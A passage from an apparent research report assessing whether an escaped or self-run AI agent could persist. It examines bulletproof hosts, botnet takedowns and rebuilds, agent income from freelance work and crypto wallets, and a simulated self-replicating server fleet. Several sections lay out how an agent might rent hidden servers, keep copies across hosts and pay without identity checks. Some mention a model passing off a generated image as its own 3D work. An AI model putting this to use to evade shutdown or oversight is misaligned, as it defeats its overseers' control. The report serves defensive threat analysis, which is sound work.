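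The seizure of Virtualine's domain affected even less of the underlying equipment than the arrest of Media Land's operator. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports that Virtualine received almost a fifth of the illicit payments that the research firm TRM Labs traced to bulletproof hosts in 2026. The seizure took away the website where customers found and bought the service. TRM cautions that this does not prove the operator has stopped working or customers have lost their servers. When the Justice Department announced the seizure, it said Virtualine was still hosting one of the illegal sites.

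Pressure can also change what a host allows without shutting it down. After a raid in 2020, a long-running Dutch host largely removed malware, phishing sites and botnet servers from its networks. Arnold believes it has since limited itself mainly to customers with pirated content and similar material, which attracts less attention from security researchers.

### Pressing the companies upstream

The McColo case is the best argument for asking upstream providers to cut off bulletproof hosts. These providers don't need a criminal conviction to drop a customer, and two of them removed a major source of spam in a day by disconnecting McColo. When McColo came back online through Telia, Telia cancelled its service a few hours later. That was just as important, because it meant McColo could not simply switch carriers.

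McColo was an unusually good target, though, because it had two upstream providers and its own addresses, and a great deal of crime was concentrated there. Merchants on MaxiDed sold servers scattered across hundreds of companies that also had lawful customers. Disconnecting them all would have done enormous damage, and the merchants would have moved elsewhere if only a few were disconnected.

In the joint guidance from November 2025, NCSC New Zealand and its partner agencies similarly warn that blocking an entire network may cut off lawful traffic, because a bulletproof host may occupy only a small part of it. Blocking may also fail to stop the host, which can obtain a new network number within days and move its addresses there. The agencies recommend deciding case by case whether to block a whole network, a range of addresses or a single address, and giving people a quick way to challenge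 a mistaken block.

The guidance suggests an industry code of conduct under which internet providers would impose temporary blocks, for example for 90 days. The blocked network or its upstream provider would then have to confirm that the abusive customers were gone, or face another block. The agencies also want providers to check who their customers are before connecting them. These checks could help against hosts that lease from legitimate companies, but they depend on how carefully the provider does them, as the forged request in the LACNIC case showed.

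Deciding which networks are bulletproof is difficult too. In *DROP These Hosting Networks Before They Get the Drop on You*, Piscitello used an AI model to compare three datasets on spam, malware and phishing with a Spamhaus blocklist. The model found 42 networks that appeared in all four. He then investigated seven networks more closely. He could not confirm that one of them was used for bulletproof hosting, but it had alarming numbers of abuse reports, and he still included it among the seven he suggested blocking first. Blocking such a network may be a sensible precaution for a company protecting its own computers, but an upstream provider that did the same would disconnect everyone on the network.

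Seizing equipment can also hurt lawful customers. When Dutch investigators took the 800 servers, anyone running an ordinary website on THE.Hosting could have lost it. MIRhosting's founder has argued that closing a legitimate infrastructure company would harm many innocent people.

A hosting company can usually avoid this by ending the lease on a single server. MaxiDed's suppliers did so 2,656 times without disconnecting anyone else. The customer can rent another server but loses money and time, and each replacement gives a supplier another chance to refuse. Cutting off an entire host makes more sense when the host runs its own network, has ignored complaints for years and has few lawful customers.

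### What an agent could get from such a host

A bulletproof host would make it easier for a self-run agent to rent a machine, because some hosts hardly check who their customers are. The agent would still need money, since MaxiDed's customers paid in advance.

The host could also give the agent time. About four in five of MaxiDed's abuse-friendly servers lasted at least until the end of their first lease, so an agent that provoked no more complaints than a typical customer could expect to keep a server for weeks. But most of those customers were doing things like sharing pirated files, and probably nobody was trying very hard to shut down any particular server. An AI company searching for an escaped model would be far more persistent and might have police help. It could also bypass the host, much as Hugging Face asked Modal in July to lock the agents out.

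The agent might not be able to rely on its host. The host profits by serving many customers, and one that attracted the attention of several governments could put the whole business at risk. The Dutch host's change of behaviour after the 2020 raid suggests that at least some operators would drop dangerous customers to save their business. The host could also demand more money or switch the agent off, and an agent with nowhere else to run would have little choice but to pay.

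An agent could reduce these risks by keeping copies with several hosts, as criminals do, but it would have to pay for all of them. The hosts might also depend on the same data centre or upstream provider without the agent knowing, because the layers that hide who is responsible from investigators also hide these dependencies from customers.

### Whether these hosts have suitable machines

Capable models generally need accelerators, which are specialised chips such as graphics processors. Neither Noroozian and colleagues' study nor Arnold's and Intel 471's accounts of the market mention accelerators, so they provide no evidence that bulletproof hosts supply the machines a large model would need.

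Even so, such machines may be available. MaxiDed's records end in 2018, before large language models created much demand for accelerators, and its customers could ask for more powerful hardware. A host that resells other companies' servers is limited mainly by what those companies will rent it. But the services researchers describe are mostly websites, command servers, and relays that hide where traffic comes from, all of which can run on cheap, ordinary machines. MaxiDed's median price of $146 a month for a whole server also suggests modest equipment.

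An agent with a small model might run on an ordinary server, though probably slowly. An agent with a larger model could use the bulletproof host for its program, files and messages, but would have to run the model elsewhere. Whoever controlled that other machine could then stop the agent without the bulletproof host's cooperation.

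## What have botnet takedowns achieved?

Criminals who rent servers have to pay a supplier, who can end the lease. A botnet avoids both problems because it runs on other people's computers, routers and television boxes. Police and technology companies have been dismantling botnets for nearly two decades, so there is a good record of how long these networks last and how often they come back.

### The parts of a botnet

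A botnet starts when malicious software gets onto machines through an unpatched flaw, a weak password or a deceptive email. The software contacts a command server for orders, such as to steal passwords, send spam or join a DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack, in which thousands of machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Some operators use the infected machines for their own purposes, and others rent them out.

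Investigators can seize a botnet's command servers or the domain names that infected machines use to find those servers. They can also clean the machines, arrest the operators or confiscate their money. Most takedowns target servers and domain names because there are few of them and investigators can act against them quickly with a court order or a company's cooperation.

Defenders usually use a seized domain name for sinkholing, which means pointing the name at their own server so that infected machines connect to it instead of to the criminals' server. The defenders can then count the machines and pass their addresses to internet providers, which can warn the owners. But the malicious software stays on each machine and keeps checking for instructions, so the criminals regain control of the machine if they find another way to reach it.

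Peer-to-peer botnets have no single command server. Each infected machine stores the addresses of some others and passes orders along, so defenders have to disrupt the connections between the machines. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) credits this design with the long survival of Sality, which police and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted in September 2026. *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (Markovic, 2026) puts its size at more than 15,000 machines, which its operators used to steal cryptocurrency. That is small for a botnet, which may also have helped it survive, since investigators had bigger networks to worry about. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* notes that the longer task of finding and cleaning the machines was only beginning.

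### Conficker after its owners left

Defenders contained the Conficker botnet, which appeared in November 2008, but did not remove it. According to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), it spread by itself through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, about a third of machines still lacked the patch. Every day the infected machines tried to contact 250 newly generated domain names. The criminals could send them commands by registering any one of these names, so the defenders had to block them all.

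Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that run domain names began working together in early 2009, about three months after Conficker appeared. They sinkholed the domain names Conficker used and cut the criminals off from most of the machines. Small errors on two occasions in March let the criminals reach part of the botnet and install a version that tried 50,000 domain names a day. In April they used it to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought for $50 to $100. They later abandoned the botnet, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people linked to the fraud.

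Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's records to track the infected machines for almost six years, focusing on 62 countries. In most of these countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the sinkholing began. Conficker did not need orders to spread, so it kept infecting machines until few vulnerable ones were left. After the peak, infections fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, half the machines would be clean after about 18 months, but 1% would still be infected after nearly ten years. Almost a million machines were still infected when the study came out.

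Six of the countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries did any better against Conficker than the rest. Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did warn customers said that some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were soon infected again. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, which suggests that the remaining victims rarely updated or replaced their computers.

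Conficker's owners got little further use from these machines, so the takedown achieved its main aim. But the machines were still a risk. About 15% of the internet addresses that Asghari and colleagues saw in the sinkhole of another botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in Conficker's. A stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6%. Both figures are high, given how few internet users had either infection.

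### Four botnets whose operators came back

The GameOver Zeus botnet, which had run since 2011, stole banking passwords. American investigators estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses. In June 2014, authorities in about a dozen countries, working with companies including CrowdStrike, Dell SecureWorks and Microsoft, broke up its peer-to-peer network and redirected the infected computers to a sinkhole. The US Justice Department reported in July that the criminals had lost control of nearly all the active machines and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%.

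The same month, criminals began spreading a new version that did not use the peer-to-peer network. It stayed much smaller than the original. Asghari and colleagues still call the GameOver Zeus operation "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown. The United States charged a Russian man with running the botnet and offered $3 million for help in arresting him, but he remained at large.

TrickBot, which dated from 2016, had infected more than a million devices by October 2020, when Microsoft used a US court order against its servers, with help from security and telecoms companies in several countries. Microsoft said that within about a week they had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, including nearly all the replacements the operators had tried to bring online. The US military disrupted TrickBot separately. But nobody had arrested the main operators, and they were sending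 out new infections within weeks. They kept TrickBot going until early 2022, when they largely gave it up for newer malware.

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details and became a service that installed other criminals' malware. The US Justice Department counted 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. German police began investigating it in August 2018, and in January 2021 they and authorities in seven other countries took control of several hundred servers. Ukrainian police arrested two people. The police then used the botnet's servers to send infected machines a file that removed Emotet in April.

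Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown. Computers infected with TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet, so its operators did not need the old machines. The partial action against TrickBot had left criminals a way to rebuild a botnet that the police had dismantled much more thoroughly. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 machines infected with Emotet, far below the earlier figure, although the two counts cover different lengths of time.

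Qakbot had been running for about 15 years when the FBI took it over in August 2023. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. The United States, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia deleted it from victims' computers and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but announced no arrests.

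By October 2023 researchers at Cisco had found that the people behind Qakbot were spreading ransomware by email. The takedown had reached their command servers but apparently not the equipment they used to send email. In December Microsoft reported a small new campaign that used Qakbot itself. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a Moscow man with leading the group and alleged that he had switched to other methods of attack after the takedown.

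### Hacked routers and rented home addresses

Some botnets are valuable mainly for their victims' internet addresses. An attacker who relays traffic through a family's router looks like an ordinary home user, and many website operators hesitate to block such addresses.

911 S5, which started in 2014, rented out access to infected home computers in this way. American investigators linked it to more than 19 million internet addresses in nearly 200 countries. The number of computers was probably lower, since one computer can have several addresses over time. The service shut down in July 2022 and came back the next year under another name. In May 2024 police in Singapore arrested its alleged operator, a Chinese national who prosecutors said had made about $99 million. Authorities in the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany jointly seized its servers and domain names. There has been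 no well-documented return since.

Demand for home IP addresses continued. In July 2026 the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, another network that sold access to such addresses, and against a botnet called Popa. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links both to DDoS malware infections.

The KV botnet was much smaller but had a more determined operator. Hackers working for the Chinese state used it to hide their attacks on American infrastructure. It consisted mainly of old Cisco and Netgear routers that no longer received security updates. In December 2023 the FBI got a court's permission to delete the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and block them from reconnecting to the botnet. Restarting a router undid the block, so its owner could accidentally expose it to infection again.

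Lumen saw the hackers trying to rebuild the network that month and blocked traffic to their servers. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that they were again using large numbers of old Cisco routers. A government is likely to keep paying for a network like this even if it makes no money. In August 2026 the FBI disrupted another botnet of household devices. *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how a different China-linked group had used it to conceal attacks on government agencies and infrastructure.

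### Repeated strikes under Operation Endgame

Police in Europe and North America have responded to these comebacks with Operation Endgame, a continuing campaign against the malware that lets ransomware gangs into company networks. In the first round, in May 2024, they struck six malware networks at once, took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 domain names and arrested four people. One of the six networks was TrickBot, which was still a target nearly four years after Microsoft's court order. Another round, in May 2025, included Qakbot among its targets.

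The campaign has continued through 2026. In June, police acted against SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, freezing money and servers and cleaning websites (Fadilpašić 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). In November, Europol and nine countries targeted Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC (Otto 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Zorz (2026), in *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*, puts the number of seized servers at 235.

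StealC was therefore a target twice in five months, so one large international operation was not enough to eliminate it. It may have recovered from the June action, or the police may have missed some of its servers the first time. Its makers sell it as a service, and different customers can run separate servers.

### The takedown of Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru appeared in 2024, and by 2025 its operators were using it for some of the largest DDoS attacks on record. In October 2025 they used it to start Kimwolf, a related botnet that could reach devices behind a home network's firewall. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) reports that Kimwolf soon controlled more than two million Android television boxes.

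Companies acted months before the police. By mid-January 2026, Lumen and its partners had disrupted more than 550 of the two botnets' command servers. Akamai, which protects websites from attack, says its work with public agencies and other companies began in late 2025. On 2 January the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf was using to spread. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets copied its method and began competing for the same devices.

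On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, cameras and routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The department thanks twenty companies and other private organisations, including Amazon, Google, Cloudflare and PayPal, for their help. The Americans seized domain names and servers, while the Canadians and Germans also targeted the people running the botnets.

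The security company Bitsight had been monitoring Aisuru's commands since February. Its *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) reports that the botnet received about 1,559 attack commands a day in the three weeks before the takedown. On the day of the seizure, the number fell from 686 to zero. The operators tried to recover, and the following week Bitsight saw 123 command server addresses that it had not seen before.

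Bitsight detected attack commands again on 15 April, nearly four weeks after the seizure. Commands may have resumed sooner, because Bitsight had lost its ability to monitor the network and regained it through a new version of the malware. From then until June, Aisuru averaged 521 commands a day, about a third of its earlier rate, with repeated breaks of several days. It went from using dozens of new server addresses a week to depending on roughly one active server at a time.

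In May, Canadian police arrested a man accused of running the Kimwolf botnet. KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reports that he faces up to ten years in prison if convicted in the United States. He has since been in American custody, but in August researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks were still tracking a working version of the botnet. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, this version finds its command servers through a public blockchain, so police have no domain company to serve with an order. The researchers do not know whether the original operators or somebody else made it.

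This version had been active since February, a month before the seizure, so the developers can't have built it in response. They may have been responding to the companies' earlier campaign against the command servers. If so, those months of smaller disruptions gave them time to prepare for the seizure.

### What made some results last

Arrests seem to help most when they remove the people who would rebuild. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) compared three malware operations that police had targeted in late 2015, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, taken one day a week for a year. Downloads of Upatre, a program that installed banking malware, fell sharply after Russian police arrested the banking malware's operators and seized equipment in Moscow. Activity on Dorkbot's servers dropped only briefly after police seized and sinkholed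 parts of its network, and its downloads barely changed.

The third operation, Dridex, grew during a 60-day campaign of sinkholing and cleaning, even though police had already arrested one of its operators. The remaining operators may have expanded it because they expected losses or wanted to retaliate for them. Activity declined later in the year. Three cases are too few to show which method is best, and downloads are only an indirect measure of how many machines a botnet controls. But the Dridex and Emotet cases suggest that arresting some members of a group is not enough if the others can carry on.

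Removing malware from infected machines makes it harder for a botnet's operators to recover. After Emotet and Qakbot lost most of their machines, their operators had to find new victims, and both botnets came back smaller. Removal does not protect the machines' owners for long if the original weakness remains, as it did in the KV botnet's old routers. It may also leave other malware behind. The Qakbot operation removed Qakbot but not the programs that Qakbot had already installed for other criminals.

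Acting against connected networks at the same time also matters. The best example is Emotet, which returned through TrickBot, a closely connected network that was still running after police dismantled Emotet. Europol addressed this problem in Operation Endgame by striking several networks together. But preparation takes time. The investigation of Emotet took about two and a half years and the joint work against Aisuru took several months, during which both botnets continued to do damage.

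### The power to clean other people's machines

Countries differ on whether the police may delete malware from a private computer. Before December 2016, a federal judge in the United States could generally authorise searches only within the judge's own district, which was impractical for a botnet spread across the country. A rule change that month lets one judge issue a warrant to remotely search infected machines in five or more districts. The FBI relied on such court authority to remove the KV botnet's malware from routers.

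An American warrant gives the FBI no general authority over machines abroad. In the Emotet case, police in other countries controlled the servers, and infected computers around the world downloaded the removal program from them. Lawyers in Germany questioned whether German law allowed police to change software on victims' computers. The concern is reasonable because a faulty removal program could break a machine in a hospital or factory, and the owner has usually not agreed to that risk.

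Remote removal also has to be technically possible. The police could remove Emotet and Qakbot because the infected machines accepted new software from whoever controlled the command servers. If a program checks that its orders come from its real operators, defenders may be able to isolate it but not delete it. Removal then depends on antivirus updates and the machines' owners, and can be slow, as it was with Conficker.

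### Whether takedowns only move crime elsewhere

Critics argue that takedowns mostly displace crime, because customers go to a rival and the operators start again. A good deal of evidence supports this. Ife and colleagues cite a study of spam from internet providers in which most takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks. Takedowns in one region also sometimes increased crime in others, although some regions benefited. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) notes that after an earlier action against websites selling DDoS attacks, the volume of attacks recovered in a few weeks. Spam also returned after McColo's disconnection.

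Very large DDoS attacks seem to have become less frequent in 2026. Cloudflare, whose network protects a large share of the world's websites, recorded 251 attacks larger than one terabit per second between July and September, down from 805 in the previous three months. Few botnets can produce attacks of this size. Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the March takedown may be the reason for the drop.

But the earlier figures fit that explanation poorly. Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 such attacks in the first half of the year, which leaves only about 130 for January to March, even though Aisuru and related botnets were running for all but the last 12 days of that period. The number rose sixfold in the three months after the takedown. Even the lower summer figure is nearly double the first quarter's. If the takedown reduced very large attacks, it did so only after a long delay, during which they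 rose far above their earlier level.

In April, police in 21 countries also targeted more than 75,000 users of services that sell DDoS attacks, which Cloudflare suggests might explain why traffic declined after that month. Meanwhile, Cloudflare found new botnets, and small attacks became much more common. Aisuru's competitors were already trying to infect the same televisions and routers, so they could take over any device it lost that remained insecure.

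However, Bitsight measured Aisuru alone and found that the botnet's orders fell by two thirds and did not recover while Bitsight was watching. Both results can be true, since a takedown can badly damage one network while total crime stays the same or rises.

The study of internet providers also found that takedowns which included seizures had the longest-lasting effects, so displacement is not inevitable. Even a few weeks' relief helps potential victims. Whether a particular network survives matters more for judging persistence than total crime does. If police destroyed a botnet and its customers moved to a competitor, the public would benefit little, but that botnet would still be gone.

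### How long they ran, and who rebuilt them

| Network | Largest reported size | Time running before the main action | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Millions of machines | About 3 months | Owners gave up; nearly a million machines still infected six years later |
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million machines | Nearly 3 years | Smaller new version within six weeks |
| TrickBot | Over 1 million devices | 4 years | Active again within weeks; largely abandoned in 2022 |
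| Emotet | 1.6 million machines | Over 6 years | Back after ten months, smaller |
| Qakbot | 700,000 machines | About 15 years | Small new campaign within four months |
| 911 S5 | 19 million addresses | About 10 years, with a break | No well-documented return |
| KV botnet | Hundreds of routers in the US | Nearly 2 years | Attempts to rebuild within weeks |
| Aisuru | Part of a group with over 3 million devices | About a year and a half | Back within four weeks at a third of its earlier rate |
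| Sality | Over 15,000 machines | 23 years | Cleaning had only begun in September 2026 |

More than half of these botnets ran for at least four years before a coordinated action reached them. The list is not a fair sample, because botnets stopped early rarely become famous. Some operators were resisting antivirus companies and smaller disruptions the whole time, while others faced little effort to stop them. The figures are better evidence of how slowly defenders organise than of how long a botnet can survive a coordinated effort against it.

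The Conficker case suggests that defenders can contain a botnet quickly. They contained Conficker in about three months because its rapid spread alarmed the whole industry, and they could act without first identifying the people behind it. Containing Aisuru took about a year and a half, even though it was also causing obvious trouble.

People rebuilt six of the nine networks, or made serious attempts to, usually within a few months. They rented new servers, wrote new versions of the malware, infected new machines or bought access to machines that other criminals had already infected. Neither GameOver Zeus nor Emotet produced its own replacement after losing its network.

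Without people to rebuild it, a botnet can linger but does not recover. Conficker kept spreading for nearly two years after its owners lost contact with most of it, and copies survived on neglected computers for years after that. But it could not rewrite its own code to get around the sinkhole, and its original owners did not return to do so.

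## Could an agent pay its way, and who could stop the payments?

People rebuilt most of the botnets that police dismantled, and often had to rent new servers to do it. A rogue agent with no human partners would have to steal replacement machines or pay for them itself. To pay, it would need to earn money, keep it safe and find sellers who would accept it.

### Earning money from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance jobs, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges find its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

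The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

The average project is worth $600. If an agent attempted every project and succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive ones, it would earn about $15 per attempt at the 2025 success rate, $95 at Fable 5's and $248 at Fable 5.2's. The Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 on each project and Fable 5 up to $150. Fable 5 would have lost money if it had spent the full $150 every time, but a model with Fable 5.2's success rate would make a profit at that level of spending.

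A real agent would earn less, because it would also have to find the work and persuade clients to hire it. It might also not know which of its work was good enough to send. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted GPT-5.5's work almost three times as often as human judges did. For one project, GPT-5.5 supplied a crude 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. A client who opened the files would probably have refused to pay.

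Success on separate projects also doesn't make a model a reliable employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

The 41.3% figure is also for a closed model, and Anthropic could cut off access to it. A self-run agent would probably have to use an open-weight model and would earn less.

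### Running a small business

Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs have tested whether an AI agent can run a shop. In the first trial, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small refrigerator and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent set prices and ordered stock, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and stricter procedures largely eliminated the loss-making weeks in the second trial. The business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making the agent research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

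Anthropic still supplied the business's premises and customers, and staff stocked the shelves. The agent could create links for collecting payments, but it had to ask a person to make each purchase. Anthropic does not say whether the profits would have covered the cost of running the models.

The agent also remained easy to fool. An employee persuaded it that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to take back control. It also nearly agreed to a type of onion contract that American law has banned since 1958. An agent relying on its own money would meet people with stronger reasons to cheat it, and it could not ask a court or a bank to get its money back.

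### Getting hired and paid

The Remote Labor Index gives each agent a client's instructions and files, so the agent never has to win the job. A freelancer usually needs a marketplace account, and the marketplace may check identity documents before it pays out. A company that hires someone directly normally wants a contract and tax details. An AI agent has no legal identity of its own, so it can't sign an enforceable contract or sue a client who refuses to pay.

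Remote workers have got around these checks by using other people's identities. In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million over about three years, which shows that employers can fail for long periods to notice who is really doing the work. But the workers needed someone in the United States to receive their employers' laptops and handle their pay, and the woman's arrest ended her part of the scheme.

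An agent could instead look for customers who don't ask who they are paying. Some people have already given AI agents control of cryptocurrency. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and notes that most such projects rely on a single source of income, typically issuing a novelty cryptocurrency. That income depends on continued public interest and on the platforms where the agent attracts it, so an agent trying to avoid attention would have trouble earning it.

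### What a wallet requires

Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name or home address. Its essential part is a private key, a secret number that lets whoever knows it authorise payments. The coins are entries in a public record called a blockchain, maintained by thousands of computers. Software can create a key in a moment, so holding money is the easiest part of the problem for an agent.

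An agent has to keep its wallet key somewhere it can use it, and anyone who gains control of that machine may be able to copy the key and take the money. If several copies of an agent share one wallet, someone who takes over one machine could take all of their money. Separate wallets avoid this, but each copy then has to earn its own money or depend on transfers from the others.

Cryptocurrency payments are public and usually irreversible. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that nobody can reverse a fraudulent transaction as the operator of an ordinary platform might. It is therefore hard to recover money from an agent, and equally hard for an agent to recover money it has lost. Because payments are public, investigators who know an agent's address can see whom it pays, which may lead them to the companies that rent it servers.

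### Identity checks on customers

Banks have to know who their customers are. In the United States, they must collect a personal customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the person's identity. For a company, they generally also have to identify the people who own and control it. An agent could not pass these checks honestly, so it would need a person or a company to hold the account, and the holder could close it.

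Regulated cryptocurrency exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, make similar checks. Allen and colleagues explain that American guidance from 2013 treats exchanges as money transmitters but exempts people who only use cryptocurrency. Regulation therefore applies mainly where money enters or leaves the banking system. An agent that received cryptocurrency and spent it directly would not need an exchange, but it could buy only from sellers who accepted cryptocurrency.

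Cloud companies check their customers' identities less consistently. The large ones usually ask new customers for a payment card and a phone number, and they often limit how many accelerators a new account can rent. Some bulletproof hosts hardly check at all. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

### Payment systems built for agents

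Several companies have recently built ways for AI agents to pay for things, some of which extend a person's existing account. Mastercard and Visa, for example, have developed systems that let an agent use a customer's card within limits the customer has approved. A bank has already checked the customer, and the customer can cancel the permission. These systems are of little use to a rogue agent unless it steals or misuses somebody's account.

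Other systems require only a wallet. With a protocol called x402, a website can require a small payment before providing a page or service, and the agent's software can pay automatically. Allen and colleagues think agents could make such small payments practical. People found it tiresome to decide whether each web page was worth a few cents, but they can give an agent a general spending policy and let it decide.

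Most of these payments use stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. This makes it easier for an agent to budget for rent. But a company normally issues the coins, and the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze them at any address. So although nobody can disable the agent's wallet, the issuer can stop the agent from spending the stablecoins in it.

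Allen and colleagues also discuss spending caps and automatic cut-offs that suspend an agent when it spends unusually fast. These would help if an agent malfunctioned and its owner had set them up, but they would not restrain an agent that had created its own wallet without them.

### The definition of a self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues define a "self-sovereign agent" as a persistent AI system that can get and allocate the resources it needs to keep operating, and can plan and act online, without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time supervision, supports itself financially, can move or copy itself between machines, and adapts when conditions change.

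They describe four levels on the way there:

- At level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts and computing power, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
- At level 2, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a particular host or account.
- At level 3, it can rent new machines and copy itself to them.
- At level 4, it can also change its own methods and code when platforms or markets change.

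Level 2 requires an agent's expected income to at least cover its expected costs, which include running the model, renting servers, other tools, transaction fees, and repeating failed work. An agent that only breaks even on average could still run out of money, because it owes rent even in bad months. It would need savings to survive those months and a further surplus to pay for copies.

Money alone doesn't protect a level 2 agent, because its host can shut it down no matter how much money it has. A level 3 agent still has to start copies faster than defenders remove them, and pay for each one.

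Qu and colleagues call these agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge four obstacles. The first was a low success rate on the Remote Labor Index, only 2.5% when they cited it in April 2026, and that obstacle has since shrunk a great deal. The other three are more serious. Few tests measure an agent's income and costs together, so a model may complete a job and still lose money on it. Small mistakes can build up over a long task. And an agent that rewrites its own instructions or code may break something that used to work.

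They also note that an agent has no legal identity, which makes ordinary banking difficult, and propose cryptocurrency as the way around this. To the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents, they reply that central control limits how common the agents become but can't rule them out. That is probably true, but it would be true even if such an agent lasted only a month before its host removed it.

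One of their proposals is to give a self-sovereign agent a limited legal status, like a company's, so that a court could fine it or freeze its funds. They warn that people might then use the agent to escape blame, so they would also keep anyone who enabled or profited from it liable. The proposal would work best on agents whose developers registered them, which a rogue agent's developer would not have done.

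### A simulated fleet that rented its own servers

The closest thing to a test of self-funded copying used fixed rules rather than a language model. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) designed a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server has its own Bitcoin wallet. Twice a day it checks its finances and either extends its lease, pays for a new server, or does nothing. A server that is about to run out of money sends what is left to another member of the fleet and lets its lease expire.

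Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the software on a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the market where it would rent servers. The simulated servers were separate compartments on one workstation, and a simulated day passed in about 22 seconds. In the results they report, the software spent no real money and rented no real servers, although they describe their system as the first self-replicating economic agent to acquire physical infrastructure through a commercial market.

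In the first test, the fleet started with €10,000 and had no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days. The first expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. Each server cost €98 a month, so the money bought about 3,060 days of server time however the fleet divided it. A single server could have lasted more than eight years on the same sum. Copying made the fleet less vulnerable to the loss of any one machine, but it used up the money much sooner.

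In the second test, the researchers supplied income, and the fleet ran for 510 simulated days, until the workstation crashed. It mostly had between 40 and 80 servers, and it started 268 and lost 190 over the run. The researchers set the income at ten times the cost of the servers because their test network was losing about half the payments. Even after those losses, the fleet received far more than it needed, so the test shows that the software worked when money was plentiful.

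Each new server also inherited a slightly altered setting for how much money to keep in reserve before starting another. While income was flowing, servers with smaller reserves multiplied about 50% faster. When income stopped, servers with larger reserves survived no better, contrary to expectations. Dogariu and Pouwelse think this was because the pauses were too short for small reserves to do much harm.

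The paper leaves open who would pay for the service, which would cost €241 a month per terabyte, about ten times as much as ordinary commercial storage. It suggests that customers might pay extra to store material that other services refuse to carry. Running a capable language model would also require a server with much better hardware, and so more income to pay for it.

Nobody in the simulation tried to shut the fleet down, and every customer could buy from the imitation market. The fleet was designed to run without a central operator, but it still had at least two central points. In reality, the whole fleet would depend on one company for its servers. Every server also installed updates automatically from the same source, so whoever controlled that source could change or stop them all.

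### How authorities have stopped criminal payments

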